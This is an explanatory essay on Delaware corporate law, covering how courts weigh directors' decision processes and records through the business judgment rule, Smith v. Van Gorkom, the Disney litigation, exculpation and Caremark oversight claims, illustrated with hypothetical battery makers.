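# Legal doctrines that reward documented decision processes

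## Background: how courts judge a decision that went wrong

Courts can judge a decision that ended badly by whether it was a good decision or by how people reached it. When the defendants are company directors, American courts mostly look at how they reached it. This is especially true in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate. Judges there consider what the directors read, whom they consulted and how long they talked. Negligence law, which covers injuries caused by carelessness, also gives procedure some weight, and a few statutes protect firms for having a set procedure. Judges reconstruct the procedure afterward from minutes, memos, emails and the testimony of the people involved. One worry is that a firm could earn legal protection by keeping good records even if it gave the decision little thought.

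Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, make batteries for electric bicycles, and each wants to switch to a cheaper cell. The cell has passed the standard safety tests, but the engineers at each company want six more months of ageing tests and estimate the chance of a serious defect at about 2 percent. Each board talks for three hours, questions the head of engineering, hears from an outside laboratory, considers the cost of missing the summer season, and votes to ship. The two discussions are almost word for word the same. After both launches, cells catch fire, customers suffer burns, and each company loses $80 million in compensation and recall costs. Alder's secretary wrote six pages of minutes, attached the engineers' memo, and noted that one director had argued for waiting. Birch's file for the day contains one line recording that the board approved the launch.

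### Outcome, substance, process and record

A court could judge four separate things here. The *outcome* is what happened, namely the fires and the $80 million. The *substance* is whether the decision to ship made sense given a 2 percent risk and the price of delay. The *process* is how the directors reached that decision, which covers the three hours, the questions and the laboratory's advice. The *record* is the evidence of that process that someone created at the time and kept. Alder and Birch differ only in the record, so any difference in how a court treats them comes from the record.

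People easily mistake a bad outcome for a bad decision. Eisenberg (2004) observed in *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* that this does little harm in car accident cases, because a driver typically had only one reasonable choice and a bad result almost always means a bad decision. Business decisions, however, leave a range of reasonable choices, some of which fail. If fifty boards each reasonably accepted a 2 percent risk of disaster, about one would suffer it, and the others would not be sued for taking the same risk.

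Knowing the outcome also distorts experts' judgment. Eisenberg described an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists reviewed files based on real cases. The files came in 21 pairs with the same patient and treatment, but the injury was temporary in one file and permanent in the other. Each doctor saw one file from each pair and judged whether the care had been appropriate. Describing the injury as permanent shifted the distribution of their judgments by 30 percent. Other experiments produced comparable results even when the researchers told people to ignore the outcome.

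Bratton and Sepe (2025), in *Substance and Process in Corporate Law*, offered another reason to prefer *process review*, which judges a decision by how people reached it, over *substantive review*, which judges whether the decision was good or reasonable. Courts, they argued, have no theory of value, so a judge who wants to know whether a merger price was right must rely on experts' models. The experts choose the assumptions behind those models, and the judge has no good way to challenge them. Lawyers, by contrast, routinely check whether a board followed a procedure. This explanation fits mergers, which Bratton and Sepe mainly had in mind, better than it fits safety, because juries in negligence cases regularly decide whether somebody should have taken a precaution without needing a theory of value.

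*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) took deference to process about as far as it can go. Allen, who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist trial court for company disputes, wrote that directors are not liable just because a judge thinks their decision was "stupid" or even "irrational", if they used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company. Eisenberg disagreed, arguing that a doctor can read all the literature on cancer and nutrition and still conclude, irrationally, that a diet cures brain tumours. Eisenberg would keep a minimal check on substance, partly because outsiders find it hard to tell directly whether directors made a proper inquiry, and an absurd decision is decent evidence that they did not.

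Eisenberg's practical point matters because a record can make a decision process look better or worse than it was. Birch had a good discussion and a poor file. Suppose the directors of a third company, Cedar, talked for only ten minutes, and their lawyer afterwards wrote six polished pages. On paper, Cedar looks like Alder. *The Delaware Way*, the state's public account of its company law, lists what courts generally consider when they ask whether directors took enough care: how much time the directors had, what information they reviewed, how critically they reviewed it, and whether they sought expert advice. A secretary can easily document the hours, the papers and the consultant's name. How critically the directors read is the factor closest to the quality of their thinking, but it shows up least in the record.

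### Who sues whom

After the fires, the burned customers can sue the company, typically for negligence. The test is whether the company behaved reasonably. CALI's *Negligence*, an open textbook chapter, contrasts this with asking what the defendant actually thought. The shareholders have a different complaint, that the directors cost the company $80 million.

Directors owe the company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to decide with the attention of a reasonably careful person in their position. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. When a decision causes the company a loss, the right to sue over it belongs to the company, and the board controls that right as it controls the company's other assets. Because boards are reluctant to sue their own members, the law allows a *derivative suit*, which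 a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* (2025) reprints the Delaware Supreme Court's 2004 test for telling such a suit from a shareholder's personal claim. Under that test, a suit is derivative if the company suffered the harm and would receive the money.

The shareholder must normally first ask the board to bring the claim, which lawyers call making a demand. Courts excuse this step when the directors are too compromised to consider the request fairly.

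In *Caremark*, both kinds of claim arose from one set of events. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid doctors who referred patients to it. After a long federal investigation, it pleaded guilty to a count of mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to government bodies and private insurers. Meanwhile, shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf to recover those losses.

The two suits protect different people. The company pays a customer who wins, but it receives the money when a derivative plaintiff wins, and none of that goes to the customer. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, restated the usual Delaware rule that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and took "stockholders" to mean those of the specific corporation. Directors therefore don't owe these duties to a cyclist with burns. If Alder's launch had injured the same customers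 but earned far more than it cost, the customers' claims would be just as strong, but the shareholders would have little to recover. The duty of loyalty does forbid directors to break the law for profit, as State of Delaware notes, but many dangerous decisions are lawful.

### Standards of conduct and standards of review

A *standard of conduct* tells a person what to do. A *standard of review* is the test a court applies when it decides whether to impose liability. The two match for drivers, who must drive carefully and are judged in court on whether they did. Eisenberg's *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review in Corporate Law* (1993) explains how and why they differ for directors, and Delaware judges took up the idea. In its 2013 *Trados* decision, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, the Court of Chancery wrote that the standard of review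 is always "more forgiving of directors" than the standard of conduct.

Suppose Birch's directors had skimmed the engineers' memo and forgotten to ask what the laboratory thought. Reasonably careful directors would have asked, so Birch's would have fallen short of the care the law requires. They would probably still pay nothing, because Delaware courts generally hold directors liable for carelessness only if it amounts to *gross negligence*, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness.

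Eisenberg justified this design by pointing to hindsight, the risk of scaring able people away from boards, and incentives, which he illustrated with an example. A company with $100 million in assets must choose between two projects that each cost $1 million. Project X has a 75 percent chance of gaining $2 million and a 25 percent chance of losing the whole investment, so its expected value is $1.25 million. Project Y has a 90 percent chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise breaks even, so its expected value is $900,000. Shareholders should want X because they can spread their money over many companies. But if directors had to make good every loss, X would give them an expected liability of $250,000 and no share of the gain, while Y would give them no liability. Outside directors of public companies, who earned perhaps $40,000 to $50,000 a year when Eisenberg wrote, would therefore always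 choose Y.

The incentive argument does not apply to the decision process, because expecting directors to read the engineers' memo first does not make them too timid to take good risks. Eisenberg accordingly defended a stricter test for how directors decide than for what they decide. The argument also does not help the company against customers such as the cyclist, who did not buy the portfolio of risky investments that shareholders may be glad to hold.

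Law professor Lyman Johnson disputed the distinction in *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). He counted only three Delaware Supreme Court cases before 1993 that used both phrases, and argued that the two standards mostly converge. On care, whether a court defers to a director depends on whether the director met the duty, so the court is applying the duty itself. Where the standards do diverge, Johnson doubted that a duty no court enforces counts as law. *The Role of Aspiration in Corporate Fiduciary Duties* (Velasco, 2012) had already defended the opposite view, that such duties bind directors even without enforcement because people obey the law for many reasons besides fear of punishment.

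This disagreement is partly about terminology, because a moderately careless director owes no damages under either definition of the duty of care. Johnson's point about care holds if the duty is only to avoid gross negligence. But Delaware's public account says the law expects directors to be reasonably careful, and if that is the duty, there is a gap between what directors are supposed to do and what they are liable for.

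### The stages of a lawsuit

A written record matters at different stages of a lawsuit, for different reasons. The suit begins with a *complaint*, in which the plaintiff must describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, and ask the court for a remedy, according to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*. A burned cyclist can do that with a hospital bill, the remains of the battery and any public information.

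Delaware's Rule 23.1 requires a derivative plaintiff to state "with particularity" what they did to get the board to act, or why they did not try. This is a higher bar than ordinary pleading, as the law firm Cahill noted in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Demand Futility May Be Pleaded With Less "Particularity"* (2020). Newspaper reports seldom supply that detail, so shareholders often begin with a *books and records demand*, a request to inspect company documents under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Since its 2025 amendment, section 220 has specified the core documents a company must produce (Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella, 2025). The shareholder would get six pages and a memo from Alder, but only one line from Birch. That line would help neither side, because it contains no ignored warning for the shareholder to quote and no discussion for the directors to show.

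Next the defendants usually file a *motion to dismiss*. In a derivative suit, they typically argue both that the shareholder should have gone to the board first and that the complaint states no valid claim, according to *The Demand Review Committee*, an article in *Business Law Today*. At this stage the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they are enough for the suit to proceed. The judge works from the complaint and the documents it draws on, so the company's own records can decide the motion before any director testifies.

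If the case survives, *discovery* follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, and lawyers can examine witnesses under oath in depositions. Birch's thin file matters less at this stage, because the directors can describe their three hours, and the laboratory's slides and the engineers' emails will be disclosed. Cedar's polished minutes also help it less, because someone will ask how long the meeting lasted. After discovery, either side can ask for *summary judgment*, a ruling without trial, by showing that no factual dispute requires a trial and that the law clearly favours its side.

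At *trial* the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A customer suing for negligence can usually have a jury. In the Court of Chancery a single judge hears the case, and a shareholder must also overcome the presumption that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith. Both sides present witnesses and documents. Birch's directors, testifying years after the fires, have an incentive to remember a thorough discussion. Alder's secretary wrote the minutes before anybody knew how the launch would turn out, which makes them stronger evidence than testimony prepared for a trial.

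The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by *settlement*, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, and the terms of a settlement often stay private. The parties can settle at any point, so the amount each side will settle for depends on which documents it has seen by then and how it expects a judge to interpret them. A derivative settlement needs a judge's approval, because the shareholder is bargaining with a claim that belongs to the company. The judge must hold a hearing and find the relief reasonable in light of the strength of the claims. In *Caremark*, Allen based that finding on numerous documents and three depositions. The evidence included the company's repeatedly revised guide to contracts with doctors, an auditor's report that found no material weakness in its controls, and an ethics manual. The company had lost about $250 million, but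 on that record Allen called the claims against the directors "extremely weak" and approved a settlement consisting of promises of closer supervision and $869,000 for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

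## The business judgment rule

Delaware judges presume that directors who made a business decision "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that it served the company. This presumption is called the *business judgment rule*, and the directors of Alder, Birch and Cedar would all start with it in their favor if shareholders sued them. A shareholder who cannot overcome the presumption will almost always lose, however badly the decision turned out.

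### What overcomes the presumption

To rebut the rule, a plaintiff has to prove that so many directors had a conflict of interest, failed to take due care or acted in bad faith that no untainted majority remains (Laster, 2026, *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*). On a board of three, that means at least two directors.

A director has a conflict if they stand to gain personally from the decision or are not independent of someone who does. For example, an Alder director who owned shares in the cell supplier would have a conflict. Due care here mainly concerns how the directors informed themselves, and the plaintiff must show that they were grossly negligent in doing so. Directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue something other than the company's interests or consciously disregard their responsibilities. Greed is the obvious motive, but Laster quoted an older opinion that also lists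 hatred, envy, shame and pride. Judges infer bad faith from the directors' actions and the circumstances.

If the plaintiff proves none of this, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning it was one logical way to advance the company's aims. Laster quoted a description of this test as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". Shipping the battery with a 2 percent risk of a serious defect would pass, and so would waiting six months.

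If the plaintiff rebuts the presumption, the court usually applies a much harder test called *entire fairness*. The directors must then prove that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair, and an honest belief that it was fair is not enough. (In a few recurring situations, such as the sale of a company, the judge applies an intermediate test called enhanced scrutiny, which asks whether the directors acted reasonably.) The choice of test often decides the case. In *DSM*, the directors did not try to prove fairness, so they would have lost if the plaintiff had rebutted the presumption.

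Directors who breach their duty of care can still avoid liability under the entire fairness standard. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Cede v. Technicolor* (1993) that such a breach shifts the burden to the directors to prove fairness (Mitchell, *Proceduralism*, 2023). Two years later, the same court agreed that Technicolor's directors had proved it. Under this approach, a poor process does not make directors liable by itself, but it allows a judge to review the substance of their decision.

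### Smith v. Van Gorkom

The best-known case on uninformed directors is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided by three votes to two in January 1985. Justice Horsey wrote for the majority.

Trans Union was a Chicago company that leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching 65 and mandatory retirement, and thought selling the company might solve the tax problem. He chose a price of $55 a share and asked the company's controller to work out whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it within five years from Trans Union's cash flow. This calculation showed what a buyer could finance, not what the company was worth. On September 13, 1980, Van Gorkom took the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Within a week Pritzker had agreed to offer $55 and, according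 to Horsey, demanded an answer by Sunday evening, September 21.

Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on the Saturday without telling most of the directors why. He told the senior managers about the deal an hour beforehand, and nearly all of them opposed it. Nine of the ten directors came. The outside directors were experienced, mostly chief executives of other companies, but nobody on the board was an investment banker or financial analyst.

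The directors listened to Van Gorkom for twenty minutes. He had not read the merger agreement, and copies arrived too late for anybody to study. The directors had no written summary of the terms, no valuation of the company and no document supporting the price. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told them that he considered $55 fair but at the low end. No director asked him why or asked to see the study behind his answer. Horsey wrote that if they had asked, Romans would presumably have told them that the study only tested whether a debt-funded buyout was feasible. The board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom, who still had not read the agreement, signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

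The shareholders would get $55 a share, a premium of about 48 percent over Trans Union's closing price of $37.25 the day before the meeting. Mitchell notes that the stock had not traded above $41 in the previous six years. The trial judge had found for the directors partly because of this premium.

Horsey answered that a premium is informative only if the price it is measured from is reliable. Trans Union's directors believed that the market undervalued the company, largely because of the unused tax credits, so they should not have treated the market price as a reliable baseline. The market price was also the price of a single share, which gives its owner no control, while Pritzker was buying the whole company. If the company had been worth $65 a share, an offer of $55 would have been $10 too low, even though it was 48 percent above the market price. The directors had no way of knowing whether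 the offer was too low in this way.

Horsey did not require an outside valuation. A study by Trans Union's own managers could have been enough, and the directors could even have relied on Van Gorkom's opinion of the price if he had a sound basis for it. They had about 36 hours before Pritzker's deadline and could have adjourned until later that day to find out whether he did.

The directors also argued that the market had later tested the price, because other buyers had months to bid. But the original agreement barred Trans Union from seeking other bids. When the board amended it in October, the directors approved the changes before anyone had drafted them, and the final text made it harder to leave the deal for a better one. The buyout firm KKR offered the equivalent of $60 a share in December, subject to financing, and withdrew within hours. General Electric's finance arm was prepared to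 offer $2 to $5 a share more than Pritzker but needed more time, which Pritzker refused to give. The board reviewed the deal at length in January, after shareholders had sued, but by then the contract bound it.

The majority found that the directors had been grossly negligent and had misled the shareholders who voted for the merger. It left the trial court to determine what Trans Union had been worth on September 20 and to award damages only if the value was more than $55 a share. The directors could therefore have owed no damages, even though they had approved the merger after a two-hour meeting without reading the contract.

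McNeilly, dissenting in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, thought the majority opinion read like "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury" and would have upheld the trial judge's decision. He pointed out that a month before the sale the board had received a study of all the company's businesses that consultants had spent 18 months preparing. The study is reasonable evidence that the directors understood the company, but weaker evidence that they knew what it was worth, since according to Horsey's majority opinion the board had never valued the whole company or considered selling it.

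The parties settled for about $23 million, or a little under $2 for each of the company's roughly 12.5 million shares. Robert Pritzker, whose family had bought Trans Union, said in *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001) that insurance covered about $10 million and the Pritzkers paid the rest, asking each director to give a tenth of his share to charity. He also said that the one-week timetable had been Van Gorkom's idea and that, as he had heard it, the consultants had arrived at $55 themselves. He was speaking twenty years later and partly at second hand, so his account does not displace the court's findings. If he was right, though, the judges misjudged the process because their evidence was incomplete.

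### The Disney litigation

In 1995 the Walt Disney Company hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president. It dismissed him after fourteen months with a severance package worth about $130 million, and shareholders brought a derivative suit. The board's compensation committee had approved the main terms of his contract at a one-hour meeting that also covered other business. Its members had a summary of the terms but no draft contract, and the pay expert who had advised on the package did not attend.

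The directors won after a 37-day trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2006. Jack Jacobs, who had questioned Pritzker at the roundtable and had since joined that court, wrote the opinion. Jacobs wrote that a committee following best practice would have had a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz could receive in each foreseeable situation, which would then have become an exhibit to the minutes. Disney's committee fell well short of this but was not grossly negligent. Two of its members had worked through the figures with the expert beforehand, and the committee had discussed how the package compared with those of other Disney executives.

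The Trans Union directors had nothing comparable, and they were selling a whole company. Together, the two cases set quite a low bar for avoiding liability. A committee can fall far short of best practice and still be protected if somebody has done the relevant analysis and the members understand the main terms.

Under *Disney*, gross negligence alone does not prove bad faith. The plaintiff has to show something closer to intent, such as a "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". The distinction matters for damages because companies can excuse directors from paying for carelessness but not for bad faith.

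### Relying on officers and experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors when they rely in good faith on company records and on information from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely in good faith on outside advisers, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care.

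The Trans Union directors unsuccessfully invoked section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Justice Horsey accepted that even an officer's informal investigation can count as a report, but it must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had not read, and Romans's study did not assess the company's value.

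In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an earlier appeal in the Disney dispute, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways a plaintiff could defeat directors' defence that they had relied on an expert. The plaintiff might show that the directors never actually relied on the expert, that they chose the expert carelessly, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. Birch's directors could rely on the laboratory for the results of battery tests, but not for whether a summer's sales were worth a 2 percent risk of fires, because a testing laboratory has no expertise in that question.

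### Why judges review the process

The case for judging directors by their process rests on three premises, one of which is that courts are bad at valuing business decisions. Bratton and Sepe support this premise by arguing that judges lack a theory of value, and they also model how managers respond to each kind of review. In their model, when a judge reviews the substance of a decision, managers act strategically toward the judge, and the results drift toward what the managers want. Procedural rules keep the results closer to what the shareholders want. This advantage would shrink if managers could go through the required steps without thinking, as Cedar's directors did in their ten minutes.

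The majority in *Van Gorkom* ordered the trial court to do a valuation, which is awkward for the premise that courts cannot do that kind of valuation. Bratton and Sepe do not deny that Delaware courts still review substance when procedure fails. They point out, however, that even in *appraisal* cases, where a judge must set the fair value of shares, that value now depends on whether the company followed a good sale process. They suggest that Delaware might drop substantive review altogether.

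The rule also rests on a premise about hindsight. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. One group heard it as a city planning hearing and had to decide whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, in case ice and debris collected under it and caused a flood. The others heard parallel evidence as a trial, in which the city had decided not to hire an operator, the river had flooded, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. Both groups had to apply the same test for how likely a flood must be to justify the cost of an operator.

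According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 percent of the students who did not know about the flood thought the city should hire the operator, while 56.9 percent of those who did know thought it should have hired the operator. With 76 participants, these percentages are consistent with 6 people out of 25 and 29 out of 51. In one version of the trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider how else events might have gone, but Kamin and Rachlinski found that this made no significant difference.

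The sample was small, and the students were not judges and did not deliberate as a jury. They also applied the ordinary negligence standard, which is stricter than the one directors face. Still, the gap is large and consistent with Eisenberg's evidence about anaesthetists.

*Finding Error* argues that it can be rational to draw conclusions from an accident when the defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has a reason not to be fully forthcoming about it. The accident is then some evidence that the risk looked high beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence* finds that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome is evidence of a decision's quality.

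Hindsight can also distort reviews of process. Once a judge knows that a launch ended in fires, three hours of discussion may look short. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) noted that judges may be poorly placed to decide whether a failed decision came from too little thought, because how long to spend on a decision is itself a business judgment. Hindsight bias is therefore a clearer reason to review decisions leniently than to review process over substance.

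The remaining premise is that directors should be free to take risks, which Eisenberg defended with the example of the two projects. Hamermesh and Strine made the related point that risk and reward tend to go together in business. Both arguments support protecting directors who take reasonable risks, but neither excuses directors from learning what those risks are.

*Process as currency with the courts* (Macey and Miller, 2009) describes the resulting practice as an exchange. It concludes that courts give a decision more deference when the board used more process to reach it. If so, it matters what the process costs and whether shareholders benefit from it.

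### Objections to buying deference with process

Daniel Fischel, a law professor, attacked *Van Gorkom* in 1985 as "one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". Fischel's main objection was that information is expensive, and directors who already know a company well may sensibly decide they have enough. Fischel predicted that after the decision, boards would pay outside advisers for letters approving the price, whether or not the letters were needed. Shareholders would bear the fees, and would also lose out when the extra expense and delay deterred potential buyers.

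Nobody ever established what Trans Union was worth, so it is unclear whether the board's haste cost the shareholders anything. The company's investment bank looked for a better offer for three months and did not produce a firm one, which Pritzker took as proof that $55 was right. But the bank was searching under an agreement that discouraged rival buyers, and KKR did offer $60 in writing.

Mitchell's objection is historical. In the middle of the twentieth century, judges deferred to directors because they trusted their expertise. Under pressure from the takeovers of the 1980s, Delaware's judges replaced this outlook, which Mitchell calls managerialism, with one Mitchell calls proceduralism. They assumed that certain steps, such as approval by disinterested directors or a shareholder vote, would produce good value, and they promised not to review the decisions of boards that took them. Mitchell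 doubts that these steps ensure good value. Better questions at the September meeting would have protected Trans Union's directors without necessarily getting its shareholders a better price.

Mitchell is right that a good process does not guarantee a good price, though a board that asks what its company is worth has a better chance of noticing a bad price. Mitchell also argues that the focus on procedure drew executives' attention away from workers and society. That is harder to show, because investors were also pushing executives in that direction at the time.

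Other critics want to give company founders more freedom. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Law and Entrepreneurial Corporate Governance* argues that Delaware courts' preference for traditional boards and formal steps has made them inhospitable to entrepreneurs, but it still supports keeping the values behind the process-based approach. All these critics accept that procedure considerably influences how judges treat directors. It has much less influence on whether directors pay damages.

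### Exculpation

In 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the corporation law. It lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for breaches of the duty of care, which lawyers call *exculpation*. The charter clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends or share purchases, or deals from which the director took an improper personal benefit. According to a free online casebook on H2O, such clauses are now standard, and liability on the facts of *Van Gorkom* would be unlikely today.

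Suppose Cedar's charter has such a clause, and its shareholders can prove that the board approved the battery after a ten-minute chat. They might well establish gross negligence, but they would recover nothing from the directors. If they allege only carelessness, a judge will dismiss the damages claim before discovery. The six pages that Cedar's lawyer wrote afterwards would have added very little protection, because the charter already protected the directors. Delaware law therefore rewards directors for documenting their care less than is commonly claimed, at least when the claim is for damages over a careless decision.

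A careful process still has some legal value because exculpation has limits. Exculpation does not stop a judge from blocking or undoing a deal, or outsiders such as the burned cyclists from suing. Since 2022, companies have also been able to exculpate senior officers, but not from claims brought by the company or in derivative suits. An executive who carelessly withheld the engineers' memo from the board could therefore still owe the company damages.

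Advisers can also be held liable. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of about $76 million against an investment bank that had helped a board breach its duty of care in selling a company. The bank could not use the exculpation clause that protected directors.

Records can also help directors show good faith and independence, which plaintiffs can still challenge despite exculpation. Such records matter most when plaintiffs claim that directors, in bad faith, failed to monitor a serious risk.

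### DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas

The business judgment rule also matters when nobody is asking for damages. *DSM* was a dispute over who should run Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Arthur Demoulas, the chief executive, owned part of the company, and his three sisters together held a majority of the votes. When an earlier board fired him in 2014, employees walked out and customers boycotted the stores, which nearly bankrupted the business. The siblings then bought out their cousins, and he returned.

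Over several years the sisters brought in three outside directors, who became a majority of the board. These directors asked for budgets and a plan for choosing the next chief executive, and got little cooperation. In 2025 they heard from two sources that Demoulas's allies were preparing another walkout. They suspended him, hired a law firm to investigate, and fired him that September after mediation failed. Demoulas argued that they had acted in bad faith to serve his sisters. After a three-day trial with nearly 500 exhibits, Laster ruled for the directors in April 2026.

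Demoulas complained that the directors had acted on rumours and should have investigated before suspending him. Laster answered that gathering information takes time and money, and that deciding how much to gather is itself a business judgment. The two opinions may seem hard to reconcile, because Horsey had faulted the Trans Union board for asking too few questions.

The facts were quite different, however. Directors need some relevant knowledge before they can sensibly decide that they know enough, and Market Basket's directors had it. They had dealt with Demoulas for years, had given him a list of their concerns the previous August, and had heard him all but dare them to fire him. They also had a specific reason to fear delay, whereas Trans Union faced no emergency except the buyer's deadline. And a suspension pending an investigation is easier to reverse than the sale of a company.

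Laster relied on testimony as well as the written record, which did not decide the case by itself. Demoulas pointed out that years of minutes showed no board requests for budgets, but his personal lawyer had generally drafted those minutes. Laster did not endorse the decision itself, writing that only time would tell whether it turned out well.

### Conflicts, waste and knowing illegality

The business judgment rule does not protect a decision when most of the directors who made it were on both sides of the deal. In theory, a court then reviews the deal for entire fairness, which includes a close look at the price. In practice, companies usually avoid this review by having people without the conflict approve the deal. Korsmo and Myers (2026), in *The Form and Function of Fairness in Modern Corporate Law*, found that approval by disinterested directors or shareholders has largely replaced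 the fairness inquiry, even when a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. Procedure still counts in such cases, but who made the decision matters most.

The doctrine of *waste* limits the substance of directors' decisions. Directors commit waste if they trade company assets for so little that no sensible businessperson could think the trade worthwhile. Plaintiffs rarely prove it. The Disney shareholders failed partly because a contract obliged the company to pay Ovitz.

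Directors also lose protection if they knowingly break the law, even when they expect the company to profit. Laster quoted a definition of bad faith that includes approving a transaction "known to constitute a violation of applicable positive law". Suppose a safety regulation had required the six months of ageing tests and Alder's directors had known it. Neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause would protect them, and the six pages of minutes would help the shareholders prove what the directors knew.

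## Directors' duty to oversee risk

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but many corporate disasters happen without the board deciding anything. Suppose Birch's purchasing department had switched to the cheaper cell without a board vote, technicians had logged overheating batteries for a year, and the directors had learned about the overheating from the news. The shareholders would have no board decision to challenge, so they would have to argue that the directors should have been watching. In Delaware this argument is called a *Caremark claim*, after the 1996 case in which Allen approved the settlement over payments to doctors.

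A shareholder can bring the claim in two forms. One alleges that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". The other alleges that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring *red flags*, meaning warnings that reached them and called for a response. Chancellor McCormick (2025) explained in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* that both forms require that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

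### From *Caremark* to *Stone v. Ritter*

Until 1996 the leading Delaware case was *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), in which the state's Supreme Court excused directors who had not noticed antitrust violations inside a large company. Allen could not overrule it. As James An (2024) points out, Allen was a trial judge approving a settlement, so his best-known remarks in *Caremark* were not binding. Those remarks nevertheless became the basis of the modern law.

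In the 1996 Caremark decision, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must set up a reasonable way of learning about problems and must act on the problems they learn about. He left the design of the system to their business judgment and accepted that no sensible system would prevent every violation. He called a claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. One study found no case in the ten years after Caremark in which the court refused to dismiss such a suit for failure to state a claim.

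The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the two-part test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had facilitated a Ponzi scheme and had not made disclosures that federal law requires to expose such crimes. Federal regulators found that its compliance programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won because the court asked only whether they had made a good-faith effort at oversight. The bank had several compliance departments and written compliance policies, the board received annual reports, and its audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter.

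*Stone* also settled that directors who knowingly neglect the job breach the duty of loyalty, because they are not acting in good faith, which the court treated as part of loyalty. Exculpation therefore does not cover the claim. The charter clause would protect Birch's directors from damages if they forgot to ask for reports on overheating batteries, but not if they agreed not to ask because they preferred not to know. Because the exculpation statute separately excludes bad faith, An considers it unnecessary to classify the breach as one of loyalty, but the result is the same.

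Whether an oversight failure is classified as carelessness or bad faith also affects who controls the lawsuit. Directors whom the charter protects from damages for carelessness can fairly consider whether the company should sue, so a shareholder who alleges only carelessness will usually lose if they sue without asking the board first. A shareholder who plausibly alleges bad faith by most of the board doesn't have to ask.

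Shapira's *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) finds that oversight cases usually depend on what judges can infer about directors' state of mind from external evidence, because directors seldom say that they are neglecting their duties. Much of that evidence is the company's own paperwork.

### Blue Bell

In 2015, listeria bacteria contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, and three people died. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the company's directors and officers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It held that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, which for an ice cream maker plainly include food safety.

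The directors had answered that managers regularly briefed them on "operational issues", but the justices did not think that general briefings amounted to a system for overseeing food safety. An regards this as a sharp change, because managers had passed reports from regulators and outside auditors to the chairman and the full board, and Allen's version of the test might well have accepted that. The stricter approach does have a practical rationale, because if managers decide case by case what to mention, directors may hear about a problem only when the managers want them to.

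More shareholder oversight claims survived motions to dismiss after *Marchand*. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) found that judges refused to dismiss four of the next nine cases, but that the claims remained difficult to plead across the 21 trial-court opinions it reviewed. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware decision on such claims since 1996 and argued that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". Boards have changed their practices in response, but courts rarely hold anyone liable.

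Shareholders have obtained large sums through settlements, though Shiman is right about judgments. Cencora's directors settled for $111 million after shareholders accused them of ignoring suspiciously large opioid shipments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Meta's leaders settled for $190 million. Investors had alleged that they ignored warnings about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm involved in a scandal over Facebook data, and then used company money to pay a $5 billion fine to protect themselves. That case was the first oversight claim to reach trial, in July 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) reported that the parties settled after one day of a planned eight.

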